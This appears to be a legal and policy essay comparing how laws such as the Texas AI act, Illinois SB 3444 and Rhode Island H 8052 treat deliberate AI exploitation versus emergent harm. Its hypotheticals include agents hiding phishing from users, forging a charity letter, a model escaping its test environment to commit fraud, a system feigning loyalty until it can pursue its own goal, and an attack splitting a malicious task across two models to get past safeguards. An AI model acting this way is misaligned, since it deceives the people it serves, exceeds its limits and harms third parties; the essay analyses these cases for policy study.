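# Regulating Deliberate AI Misuse and Emergent AI Risks Differently

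## Deliberate exploitation, emergent harm and what it means to regulate them differently

Companies and governments use AI systems to sell, hire, drive and trade, and these systems sometimes harm people. In some cases, someone at the company chose the harmful behaviour, or discovered it and kept it because it made money. In others, nobody asked for the behaviour, and it arose from training or from several systems reacting to one another. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether regulators should treat the two kinds of case differently and, if so, which deserves stricter rules. AI makes this old legal question harder. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that many areas of law make liability depend on what the actor intended, and an AI program does not have intentions in the way a person does.

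In the first of two invented cases, a company sells a companion chatbot. Its analysts notice that customers who call themselves lonely buy more paid extras when the bot sounds hurt at the end of a conversation, so the product team tunes the bot to sound hurt. Over a year, ten thousand customers each spend $40 they would otherwise have kept.

In the other case, two firms each offer a shopping agent, an AI program that buys household goods on its own. Each agent has learned to bid 1% above the last price, because that reliably secures the goods. When prices are otherwise stable, customers pay 1% extra. But when the two agents compete for the same goods, each bids 1% above the other's last bid, and after twenty bids the price is 22% higher. Over a year, ten thousand customers overpay by $40 each.

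Both groups of customers lost $400,000. An investigator could find a memo at the chatbot company recording the decision to exploit its customers, but no such memo exists at the two shopping firms.

The chatbot company's conduct is *deliberate exploitation*, which means that a company uses or designs an AI system for gain while knowing that this causes or is likely to cause the harm in question. The company need not want the harm. Its product team wants revenue and knows that earning it leaves people poorer. The overcharging is *emergent harm*, which is harm from AI behaviour that no person specified or sought. In *third-party misuse*, a user or outsider uses the system harmfully and against its provider's purpose, as when a fraudster gets the companion chatbot to write romance scams.

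Much of the writing on AI risk uses "misuse" to mean only misuse by third parties. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define it as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a developer cannot misuse its own chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places companion apps in the last group alongside job losses. These schemes are reasonable for choosing safeguards or organising evidence, but they give regulators no clear place for a company that causes harm in pursuit of profit.

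"Emergent" also has more than one meaning. One is unexpected behaviour by a single model. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a fictional email assistant that learns from whether users send its suggested replies. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about the recipient, so over time it teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and take offence. The company did not design it to do this, and its staff later wish they had asked users how they felt.

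In the other sense, the effect exists only when several systems interact. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call a behaviour emergent when a system of interacting parts shows it but no part does alone. They exclude small effects that only add up, as well as the common machine-learning usage in which an ability is "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The standard real example of harm from interaction is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and US shares lost about $1 trillion within roughly 15 minutes.

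The two senses call for different tests. A patient tester could discover the email assistant's effect on users by studying that assistant alone. A tester with one shopping agent will measure an overpayment of 1% and pass the agent. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in 2025 that no framework required or even enabled laboratories to evaluate how their agents behave with other laboratories' agents. The evidence on interaction is uneven, though. Hammond and colleagues call the most dramatic possibility, that a group of advanced agents acquires goals or abilities of its own, "quite speculative", and they had no case study of it.

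### Whose purpose counts

Whether a harm is "deliberate" depends on whose purpose is meant. The *developer* trains a system, the *deployer* puts it into service under its own authority, and the *user* operates it. Suppose the chatbot company had rented its model from a developer whose terms forbid manipulation. The hurt-sounding bot would be a customer's misuse of the model from the developer's perspective, but the business plan from the perspective of the company, which is the deployer. The lonely user wanted someone to talk to. A law against "deliberate" harm that doesn't specify whose purpose counts could apply to any of these parties or none.

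People who compile incident records face the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents to compare them with what companies had told investors. It took its definitions of provider and deployer from the EU AI Act, under which a person using AI privately is not a deployer, and set aside the databases' own labels. One database had listed both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as "deployers".

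Ayres and Balkin would give each party a duty that fits its role, since one company may train a model, another adjust it and a third offer it to the public. They would also hold designers responsible for what is usually called *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside a system's stated purpose that its provider should have expected from ordinary human behaviour. If a model will obviously attract people who want to defame their enemies, its developer cannot defend itself by saying that defamation was never the model's purpose.

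Even inside one company, it can be hard to identify who held a given purpose. One employee knows how the team tuned the bot, another reads the complaints, and perhaps nobody does both. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes how judges still convict corporations by adding together what several employees knew, or by attributing one employee's state of mind to the firm. The paper calls this an explicit legal fiction, under which a company can "know" something no single employee knew, and which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account. Emergent harm can also become deliberate exploitation over time, as it does if the shopping firms read their customers' complaints, work out the cause and leave the agents running because sales are good.

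### The ladder of fault

A *fault standard* is the state of mind or lack of care that an accuser must show before someone is liable. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Below these is *strict liability*, under which defendants are liable for harm they caused, however careful they were.

| Fault standard | What the accuser must show | AI example |
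|---|---|---|
| Intent | Causing the harm was the defendant's conscious object | A user writes prompts in order to get false accusations against a politician, then publishes them |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the harm was practically certain | The chatbot company tunes its bot after its own figures show that lonely customers will overspend |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Testers warn that a counselling bot sometimes encourages self-harm, and the firm launches it on schedule |
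| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk | A developer never checks whether its model invents crimes for real people |
| Strict liability | The defendant's system caused the harm | The shopping firms refund their customers although they had tested the agents with every known method |

The boundaries between these mental states are not always clear. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, intent includes knowing with substantial certainty that harm will result, so intent and knowledge merge. The chatbot company could not disprove intent by saying that it only wanted revenue. Negligence in the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from reasonable care, whereas a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that the defendant fell short of reasonable care.

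The line between negligence and recklessness is especially hard to draw for AI developers, because their own systems generate so much evidence about risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a "reasonable AI developer" standard and compares developers with the tugboat operator in a classic American negligence case, who had no working radio and so could not receive storm warnings. A developer with warning signs in its own test results is arguably in a worse position. If someone there read the results and disregarded them, the developer may have been reckless rather than negligent.

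Proof of a more culpable state of mind also satisfies a less demanding requirement. Under the Code, a prosecutor who has to show negligence succeeds by showing recklessness, knowledge or purpose. So a negligence rule already covers the chatbot company, while a rule that requires intent excludes everyone with a less culpable state of mind. Because of this asymmetry, the choice between an *intent-based rule* and an *effects-based rule* matters most for emergent harm. The first applies (or applies in full) only if the defendant meant to bring about the prohibited result, while the second depends on what a system does or risks doing. Ayres and Balkin worry that intent-based rules could exempt the use of AI from liability altogether, and they would hold the people behind the program to objective standards such as reasonable care.

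Under a standard of reasonable care, the shopping customers may still recover nothing. Hammond and colleagues observe that neither developer nor user might be liable if neither intended the harm or reasonably ought to have expected it. They add that courts have so far decided few cases on what either should expect from an AI agent. The loss must also be divided between two firms. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, could help with that, but only once a court has found somebody responsible.

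### Four ways for a rule to be strict

*Stringency*, or how demanding a rule is, has at least four parts: the fault standard, the burden of proof, the size of the penalty, and the duties a company must carry out before release. A legislature can tighten one and loosen another, and existing law often does. The less an accuser has to prove about the defendant's state of mind, the milder the sanction tends to be. A copyright owner in the United States need not prove that an infringer meant to infringe, but proof of wilfulness raises the available damages to as much as $150,000 per work. The *Model Penal Code* allows some offences that require no fault, but grades them lower. Gervais and Nay note that in tort, intentional acts bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish.

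*Acting with AI* (2026) defends fault-based liability for most harms involving AI agents and would confine strict or product liability mainly to cases where the AI is a pure tool. It concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when no record of the interaction exists, but adds that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. On that reasoning, a legislature could keep negligence as the standard but require the firm to prove that it had been careful.

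Regulators can impose duties on developers before release without identifying anyone at fault. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* describes third-party misuse as a chain in which someone gains access to a dangerous capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences. Limits on what a company releases act at the start of the chain, and punishment acts at the end. Early limits stop more harm but also block more legitimate use, so Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where those are enough. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* proposes varying the response by urgency and possible consequences, and does not include intent among the criteria. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Few laws impose such duties so far. The *International AI Safety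 Report 2026* describes AI risk management as largely voluntary, with a small number of regimes starting to make parts of it compulsory.

One country might fine companies up to $10 million for manipulating customers, provided the regulator proves that they knew, and require nothing before launch. Its neighbour might have no fines, but make firms refund every loss their systems cause and test their agents against competitors' agents before launch. The shopping firms would have nothing to worry about in the first country. The chatbot company would have more to lose there if the memo exists, but more to lose in the second country if it doesn't, so it would be odd to call either country simply the stricter one.

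### Where the distinction came from

People already usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the practice in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Their best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The death was unintended, but calling it an accident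 leaves out the engineers' decision and the pressures behind it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for a third, "structural" perspective for cases where changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk, because the incentives would remain. The shopping agents are such a case. If one firm retrains its agent to bid less eagerly, it loses stock to the other firm and has a reason to reverse the retraining.

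Critch and Russell base their taxonomy on accountability. For any society-wide harm, they ask in turn whether one identifiable group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm, whether they intended it, and whether they were acting for a state. They use the answers to sort harms into six types: diffusion of responsibility, impacts bigger than expected, impacts worse than expected, willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

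*Willful indifference*, where creators allow harm as a side effect of a goal such as profit, is the closest earlier category to deliberate exploitation. In the accompanying story, a firm called X-corp runs an automated system that tries out product changes and keeps whatever attracts users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees object, but the firm keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside auditor finds no conclusive evidence, because the system is opaque and no law requires it to be transparent. The harm was emergent at first but became deliberate when X-corp let it continue. A rule that applied only if a firm knew about the harm would give X-corp a reason not to look too closely.

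Negligence has never fit well into these schemes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Classifications still use intent to sort risks. MIT's AI Risk Repository includes it in its causal taxonomy, and Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by whether the human or the AI has the bad intent, while warning that their categories overlap.

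Hammond and colleagues give the fullest account of interaction between AI agents. They distinguish failures by what the agents were supposed to do: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where people wanted competition, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high. Seven factors can produce these failures: information asymmetries, where agents hold private information; network effects, where small changes in who connects to whom may alter a whole network; selection pressures, where training and competition may favour bad dispositions; destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another may set off feedback loops, as the shopping agents did; problems of commitment and trust, where agents may be unable to make promises that others believe; emergent agency, where a group may acquire goals or abilities its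 members lack; and multi-agent security, where many agents together open new routes for attack. Attackers can also exploit interaction deliberately. In one experiment they describe, an adversary split a malicious task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few, and obtained a result that neither would or could have produced alone.

There are three main views on how regulators should treat the distinction. One is that deliberate exploitation deserves stricter rules because the company knew about the harm, gained from it and could have stopped. Another is that emergent harm needs stricter rules because the threat of punishment does little when nobody chose the behaviour, so companies must look for such behaviour before release. The third is that regulators should apply one standard to the harm or the risk of it, whatever anyone intended.

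## The case for stricter rules on deliberate exploitation

The case for putting the strictest rules on deliberate exploitation rests on four premises:

1. People who choose to cause harm, or who go ahead knowing that they will cause it, are more blameworthy than people whose systems surprise them.
2. A company that chose a harmful practice can stop at will, so a threat of punishment can change what it does.
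3. The incentives that lead companies to exploit people are knowable in advance, so legislators can act before the harm happens.
4. Punishing companies for behaviour that nobody foresaw discourages useful work.

Blame, control and knowable incentives are reasons for strict rules on deliberate exploitation. The case for lenient rules on emergent harm is separate and depends mostly on the premise about useful work.

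According to the argument from blame, the companies in the two invented cases deserve different treatment even though their customers lost the same amount. The chatbot company knowingly took advantage of lonely people. To foresee the harm, the engineers at the shopping firms would have had to imagine a competitor's agent with the same bidding habit as their own, and the overpayments went to the sellers. Tort law draws a similar distinction by treating intentional wrongs more harshly.

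The chatbot company could also retune its bot within a day of hearing that a fine was likely. The same threat would do little at the shopping firms as long as nobody there knew there was anything to stop.

*To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, Strauss et al., 2024) argues that when a company can profit by using its AI model against society's interests, the resulting risks are predictable because the company's incentives are knowable. The paper presents these risks as an exception to the view of David Collingridge, a scholar of technology, that trying to predict the risks of a new technology is hopeless. Its main example is Amazon, where shoppers tend to click on the results at the top of the page even when Amazon has sold those places to advertisers. The most-clicked advertised products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives, and Amazon's own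 algorithms for quality, price and popularity ranked them 33% lower. Amazon replied that it clearly labels advertisements and that the research overstated limited data.

This argument is a stronger case for early rules than for punishment. O'Reilly and co-authors want companies to disclose how they make money from their algorithms, and users to be able to move easily between services. They also think the race for profit encourages technological risks that are hard to predict, so the same incentives can also lead to emergent harm. Knowing a company's incentives helps regulators decide where to look for exploitation, but it doesn't establish whether anyone there chose it.

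*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) uses a thought experiment to illustrate the worry that liability could stop useful work. Humans have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, fences it off and sells the water. Ball argues that if the seller were liable for everything anyone did with intelligence, the intelligence industry would not last long. Ball also points to the 1980s, after American courts had made it much easier to sue manufacturers. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment found insurance unaffordable, and some could not get it at all.

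The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, takes a similar position in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*. It wants the law to target people who do wrong with AI, and it objects to lawsuits against the makers of general-purpose tools over what users did. But a16z and Ball are both mainly worried about customers who misuse a model. Ball would leave a developer liable when its own system does damage that no customer asked for.

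### The Texas act

Texas has made intent central to its AI law, but its legislators first considered a much broader bill. That bill would have required companies to assess risks before deployment and made biased results illegal even if nobody intended them. Businesses objected and the bill died in committee, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026). A narrower bill became the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

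The act forbids anyone to:

- develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person, or crime;
- develop or deploy one with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution;
- develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, such as people of a particular race, sex or religion;
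- develop or distribute one with the sole intent of producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes;
- intentionally develop or distribute one that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child.

Government bodies also may not score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, or use AI to identify people from biometric data without consent if doing so infringes their rights.

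The invented chatbot company breaks none of these rules. It exploited lonely people for money, but it didn't aim at self-harm or crime, and lonely people are not a protected group. Suppose its bot did encourage some users to hurt themselves, and managers knew but kept it running because those users paid well. They would have known about the harm without aiming at it. The act does not define intent, so a Texas court would have to decide whether such knowledge counts as intent. "Sole intent" is narrower still, because almost any company can argue that it also wanted to make money.

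Under the Texas act, "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate." A disparate impact is an effect that falls harder on one group, whether or not anybody planned it. If a hiring program rejects women twice as often as men, that figure alone does not show that the employer broke the act. The law firm Duane Morris warns that the employer may still have broken federal employment laws, which allow claims based on unequal outcomes. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, pointed out in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the act adds little on that point.

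The words "by itself" leave room to use unequal results alongside other evidence. The act contains no test for inferring intent, but it lets the attorney general demand records from which a court might infer it. These include the system's purpose and intended use, the kinds of data that went into it, the metrics used to judge its performance, its known limitations, and how the company monitors it after release. If the employer's own tests had revealed the gap between men and women, and managers had turned down a cheap fix, the rejection figures would be much stronger evidence of intent. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), read the act as covering intentional uses and deliberate design choices. They think it will not be enough to show that a bad result came from a generally designed tool.

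Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and victims cannot sue under it. The attorney general must first notify the company, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within 60 days, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues. State licensing agencies can then add sanctions, including a penalty of up to $100,000, if the attorney general recommends it.

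The cure period fits the premise about control, since a company that can stop at will can stop within 60 days. But it fits poorly with the premise about blame, because a company that set out to discriminate can avoid any penalty under the act by stopping once the letter arrives. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. This is odd because most of the act's prohibitions depend on purpose, and deliberate discrimination doesn't result from a lack of care.

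Enforcement of the Texas act has been slow. The attorney general can use the act's investigative powers only after receiving a complaint through an official website. That website was not yet running in late May 2026, and Duane Morris expected it to launch by 1 September. The law firm Skadden noted in *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) that the attorney general can still act on violations found in investigations under other state laws. But by 5 June 2026 the state had sued nobody and imposed no penalties under the act, according to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026).

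Texas did bring a major AI case that October, but under an older law. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive trade practices (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and require outside approval of new models. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to reduce risks and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry.

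Paxton's office described something close to deliberate exploitation. In a statement quoted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026), it attributed the harms to OpenAI's pursuit of fortunes "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". The court filing also accuses OpenAI of introducing ChatGPT carelessly, which would be negligence. The state can make both accusations more easily under a law that does not require proof of a harmful purpose. Driscoll had observed in June that the deceptive practices law has a lower threshold of proof than the AI act.

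Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the AI act, so its effect depends heavily on who holds that office. Klibanoff noted that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was financing Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had not acted on the sexual deepfakes people made with Grok. Texas has since elected a new attorney general and governor, who have promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

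### Illinois and the liability shield

Texas penalises some intended harms and leaves unintended harm to other laws. In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham proposed going further by removing liability for some unintended harm. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), covered "frontier" models, the largest and most advanced ones, which it defined as models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

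The bill would protect a developer that had published certain safety documents from liability for a "critical harm", unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human did it. This includes crimes that require only negligence.

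The shield expressly covers emergent harm, but only the most severe. Suppose that an AI agent running a city's water treatment changes the chemical dose on its own and poisons people, and that its developer was negligent but not reckless. If the agent seriously injures 90 people, they can sue the developer under ordinary law, but if it injures 110, the developer is not liable as long as it published the documents. The shield therefore denies compensation in the cases with the most victims, though a supporter could answer that those claims are also the most likely to bankrupt a developer.

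To qualify, a developer would have to publish and follow a safety protocol before releasing the model. The protocol would have to summarise how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms, what level of risk it treats as critical, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it secures and monitors the model. At release, the developer would also have to publish a transparency report summarising its test results. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both documents. The bill let the developer set its own risk thresholds and did not require an independent check. A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

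Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic preferred another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and created a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. As Munis describes it, this liability depends on what the model did to the child rather than on the developer's intent.

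In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill for other reasons, and some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprinted a report of her testimony from the newsletter *Transformer*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which began as SB 3261.

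SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without having passed either chamber (BillTrack50, 2026). SB 3261 had no recorded votes under its own number by mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed its successor, SB 315, on 6 July as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act requires the largest developers to write and follow a safety framework, and outside auditors to check that they do. These duties apply even to a developer who means no harm, whereas the shield in SB 3444 would have depended on the developer's state of mind.

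### Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Ball proposes one for AI developers, in which a government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies it if it meets the standards. While certified, the developer is not liable in tort when other people misuse its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can cancel that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses protection. Ball hopes this will stop developers from all joining the most lenient body.

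Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from OpenAI's secure test environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the fraud, so it is an emergent harm, and Ball thinks OpenAI could and should face tort liability for it. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would also still apply.

The proposal therefore distinguishes the developer's conduct from other people's misuse, rather than intended harm from unintended harm. It would not shield the two shopping firms either, since their customers used the agents as advertised. SB 3444, by contrast, would have shielded a negligent developer whose model escaped and caused enough damage. Like Ball's plan, the Texas act does not hold a defendant liable when another person uses its system for a forbidden purpose, but it gives that protection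 to every company, without an audit.

| | Texas act | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Back in committee in May 2026 | Academic proposal |
| The company meant to cause the harm | Penalty if the harm is on the act's list | No shield | Ordinary liability |
| The model did something nobody intended | No penalty under the act | Shield for critical harms, unless the developer was reckless | Ordinary liability |
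| A customer misused the model | No penalty for the developer under the act | Shield for mass-casualty weapons, unless the developer was reckless | Shield, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| What a company must do to qualify | Nothing | Publish a safety protocol and a test report | Pass a yearly private audit |

Ball suggests legislators could limit the safe harbour to smaller harms, for example incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the law could presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or remove the protection entirely. SB 3444 did the reverse, with a shield that began at $1 billion.

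### Objections and replies

A threat of punishment works only if the company expects somebody to prove the case, and intent is hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to show that a company had acted intentionally when AI was involved. She added that state of mind does not usually matter in law when an activity is highly dangerous. The lack of cases under the Texas act so far is consistent with her worry, but the act is too new for that to prove much.

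Supporters can reply that exploitation for profit tends to leave records, because a company has to measure a practice to learn that it is profitable. The chatbot company had figures on what lonely customers bought when the bot sounded hurt. Outsiders can sometimes collect evidence too, as O'Reilly and co-authors did with Amazon's prices. This reply is good if the law requires knowledge but much weaker if it requires purpose, because sales figures can show that managers knew who was paying without showing that they wanted anyone to suffer. The difficulty of proof is therefore a stronger objection to the wording of the Texas act than to strict rules on deliberate exploitation.

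Companies can get around a knowledge requirement by choosing not to find out, as X-corp could have done in Critch and Russell's story. The chatbot company could tell its analysts not to study lonely customers separately. SB 3444 would have given developers a similar reason not to look, because it exempted them from publishing new documents if they did not reasonably foresee any material difference between a new model and one they had already evaluated. The word "reasonably" limits the excuse, but a developer that examined its new model closely would still have been more likely to find a difference and lose the exemption.

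Criminal law partly addresses wilful ignorance. The *Model Penal Code* treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. An instruction not to study lonely customers would be useful evidence of such awareness, particularly if the company's income plainly depended on them. The Texas act instead exempts a defendant from liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing or through feedback from others. This may encourage testing, but the clause does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds.

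Neither answer covers a company that suspected no problem because it never looked for one. Legislators could require every company to test its systems, but that duty would apply before anyone had chosen to do harm. Supporters of stricter rules on exploitation would then be adopting the main remedy favored by people who worry more about emergent harm.

The objection to the argument from blame is that victims lose just as much when nobody planned the harm, as happened to the shopping customers. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan would make it easier for such victims to sue by having courts let their cases go to a jury if a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, even without further evidence that the developer was careless.

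One reply is that compensation and punishment are separate, so a legislature could make both companies repay their customers and fine only the chatbot company. I think this reply succeeds, but it does not justify laws that leave victims with nothing. Penalties under the Texas act go to the state, and SB 3444 would have stopped some victims from recovering anything from a negligent developer. Ball argues that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury scheme. But the vaccine scheme pays the people it covers, and the outline of Ball's proposal includes no fund for victims of misuse.

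Ordinary negligence law already protects a company that took reasonable care and still failed to foresee a harm. A legislature would discourage that company's useful work only if it went beyond negligence to strict liability. SB 3444 went the other way and protected careless companies. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

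Ball replies that negligence law would not stay moderate in practice. Courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost any harm is foreseeable from a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do. Juries with no expertise would set standards case by case, and victims would tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault. These are serious reasons to want clearer standards, and the audits in Ball's plan are one way to get them, but they are weaker reasons for a shield like the one in SB 3444, which would have protected careless developers without any audit of their work.

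## The case for stricter rules on emergent harm

Supporters of stricter rules on emergent harm think that victims of AI agents will often be unable to prove negligence, even when an agent has plainly done wrong. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice.

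The user intended no harm and took reasonable care, so the victims cannot recover from the user. To recover from the developer, they would have to identify a precaution it failed to take that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution. A user who had ordered the phishing would be liable under existing law. The *responsibility gap* argument is that existing law already covers people who do wrong with AI, so legislators should concentrate on cases in which an AI system does wrong and no human is at fault.

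Weil expects courts to leave the gap open because they define carelessness narrowly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil thinks courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

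Supporters add that only the developer can do much to reduce the risk. It can change the system's architecture, pay for research on controlling models, and test a new model internally before releasing it. The victims of the phishing emails can do none of this, and since they aren't customers, they cannot switch to another company.

A fault in a model can also recur wherever the model runs. Thousands of firms may build products on one model, whereas a crooked employee cheats only the people they deal with. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how errors and emergent behaviours spread from a base model into applications in fields from medicine to logistics, and persist as other firms adapt the model.

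Finally, some emergent harms would be irreversible. Legislators can study the first cases of a new kind of fraud and then write a rule, but they cannot do that after a system has escaped human control or caused so much damage that courts no longer function. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a system that understood its situation might pretend to serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to pursue a more ambitious goal. On this precautionary argument, waiting for proof could do far more harm than adopting an unnecessary rule, which legislators could later repeal.

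But unnecessary rules can last for decades. By Weil's own account, regulation almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear power in the United States, although nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. Burning coal instead caused deaths, which were also irreversible.

Irreversibility also gives no reason to regulate emergent harm more strictly than misuse. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with a model's help would be as irreversible as one that a model caused by itself. Likewise, a model that explains how to build a weapon will do so wherever it runs, and usually only its developer can retrain it. The case for stricter rules on emergent harm therefore depends mostly on the responsibility gap.

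### Rhode Island's House bill 8052

In February 2026, Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), usually called H 8052, to close the gap in Rhode Island.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book five nights in Providence for less than $900. The hotel charges $300 a night but offers relief workers half price. The agent forges a letter from a charity, books the room at $150 a night and sends the user an ordinary confirmation. The hotel loses $750. One company trained the agent's model, and a travel firm added the booking software and sells the agent.

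Under existing law, the hotel would probably lose even if it proved that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing strangers a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and compares it to a case in which a famous stock trader carelessly lets a talking parrot escape. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's share tips cannot sue the trader.

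H 8052 would make developers strictly liable, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". But it applies only if the system's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had "an adult human of sound mind" done the same. A person who forged the letter would have committed fraud, so the hotel's claim meets this condition. The hotel must also show that the forgery caused its loss, and directly enough for the law to count it. The bill does not cover defamation.

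The next condition is that neither the user nor any intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. An intermediary is anyone who fine-tuned the system, built software around it or otherwise modified it (here, the travel firm). The user wanted a cheap room and had no reason to expect a forgery. If the travel firm had also taken reasonable care, the developer would owe the hotel $750. As Weil put it when defending an earlier version, "the buck should stop with the model developer." The hotel may still struggle to prove that the user and the travel firm were not at fault, because it does not have the records of what they told the agent.

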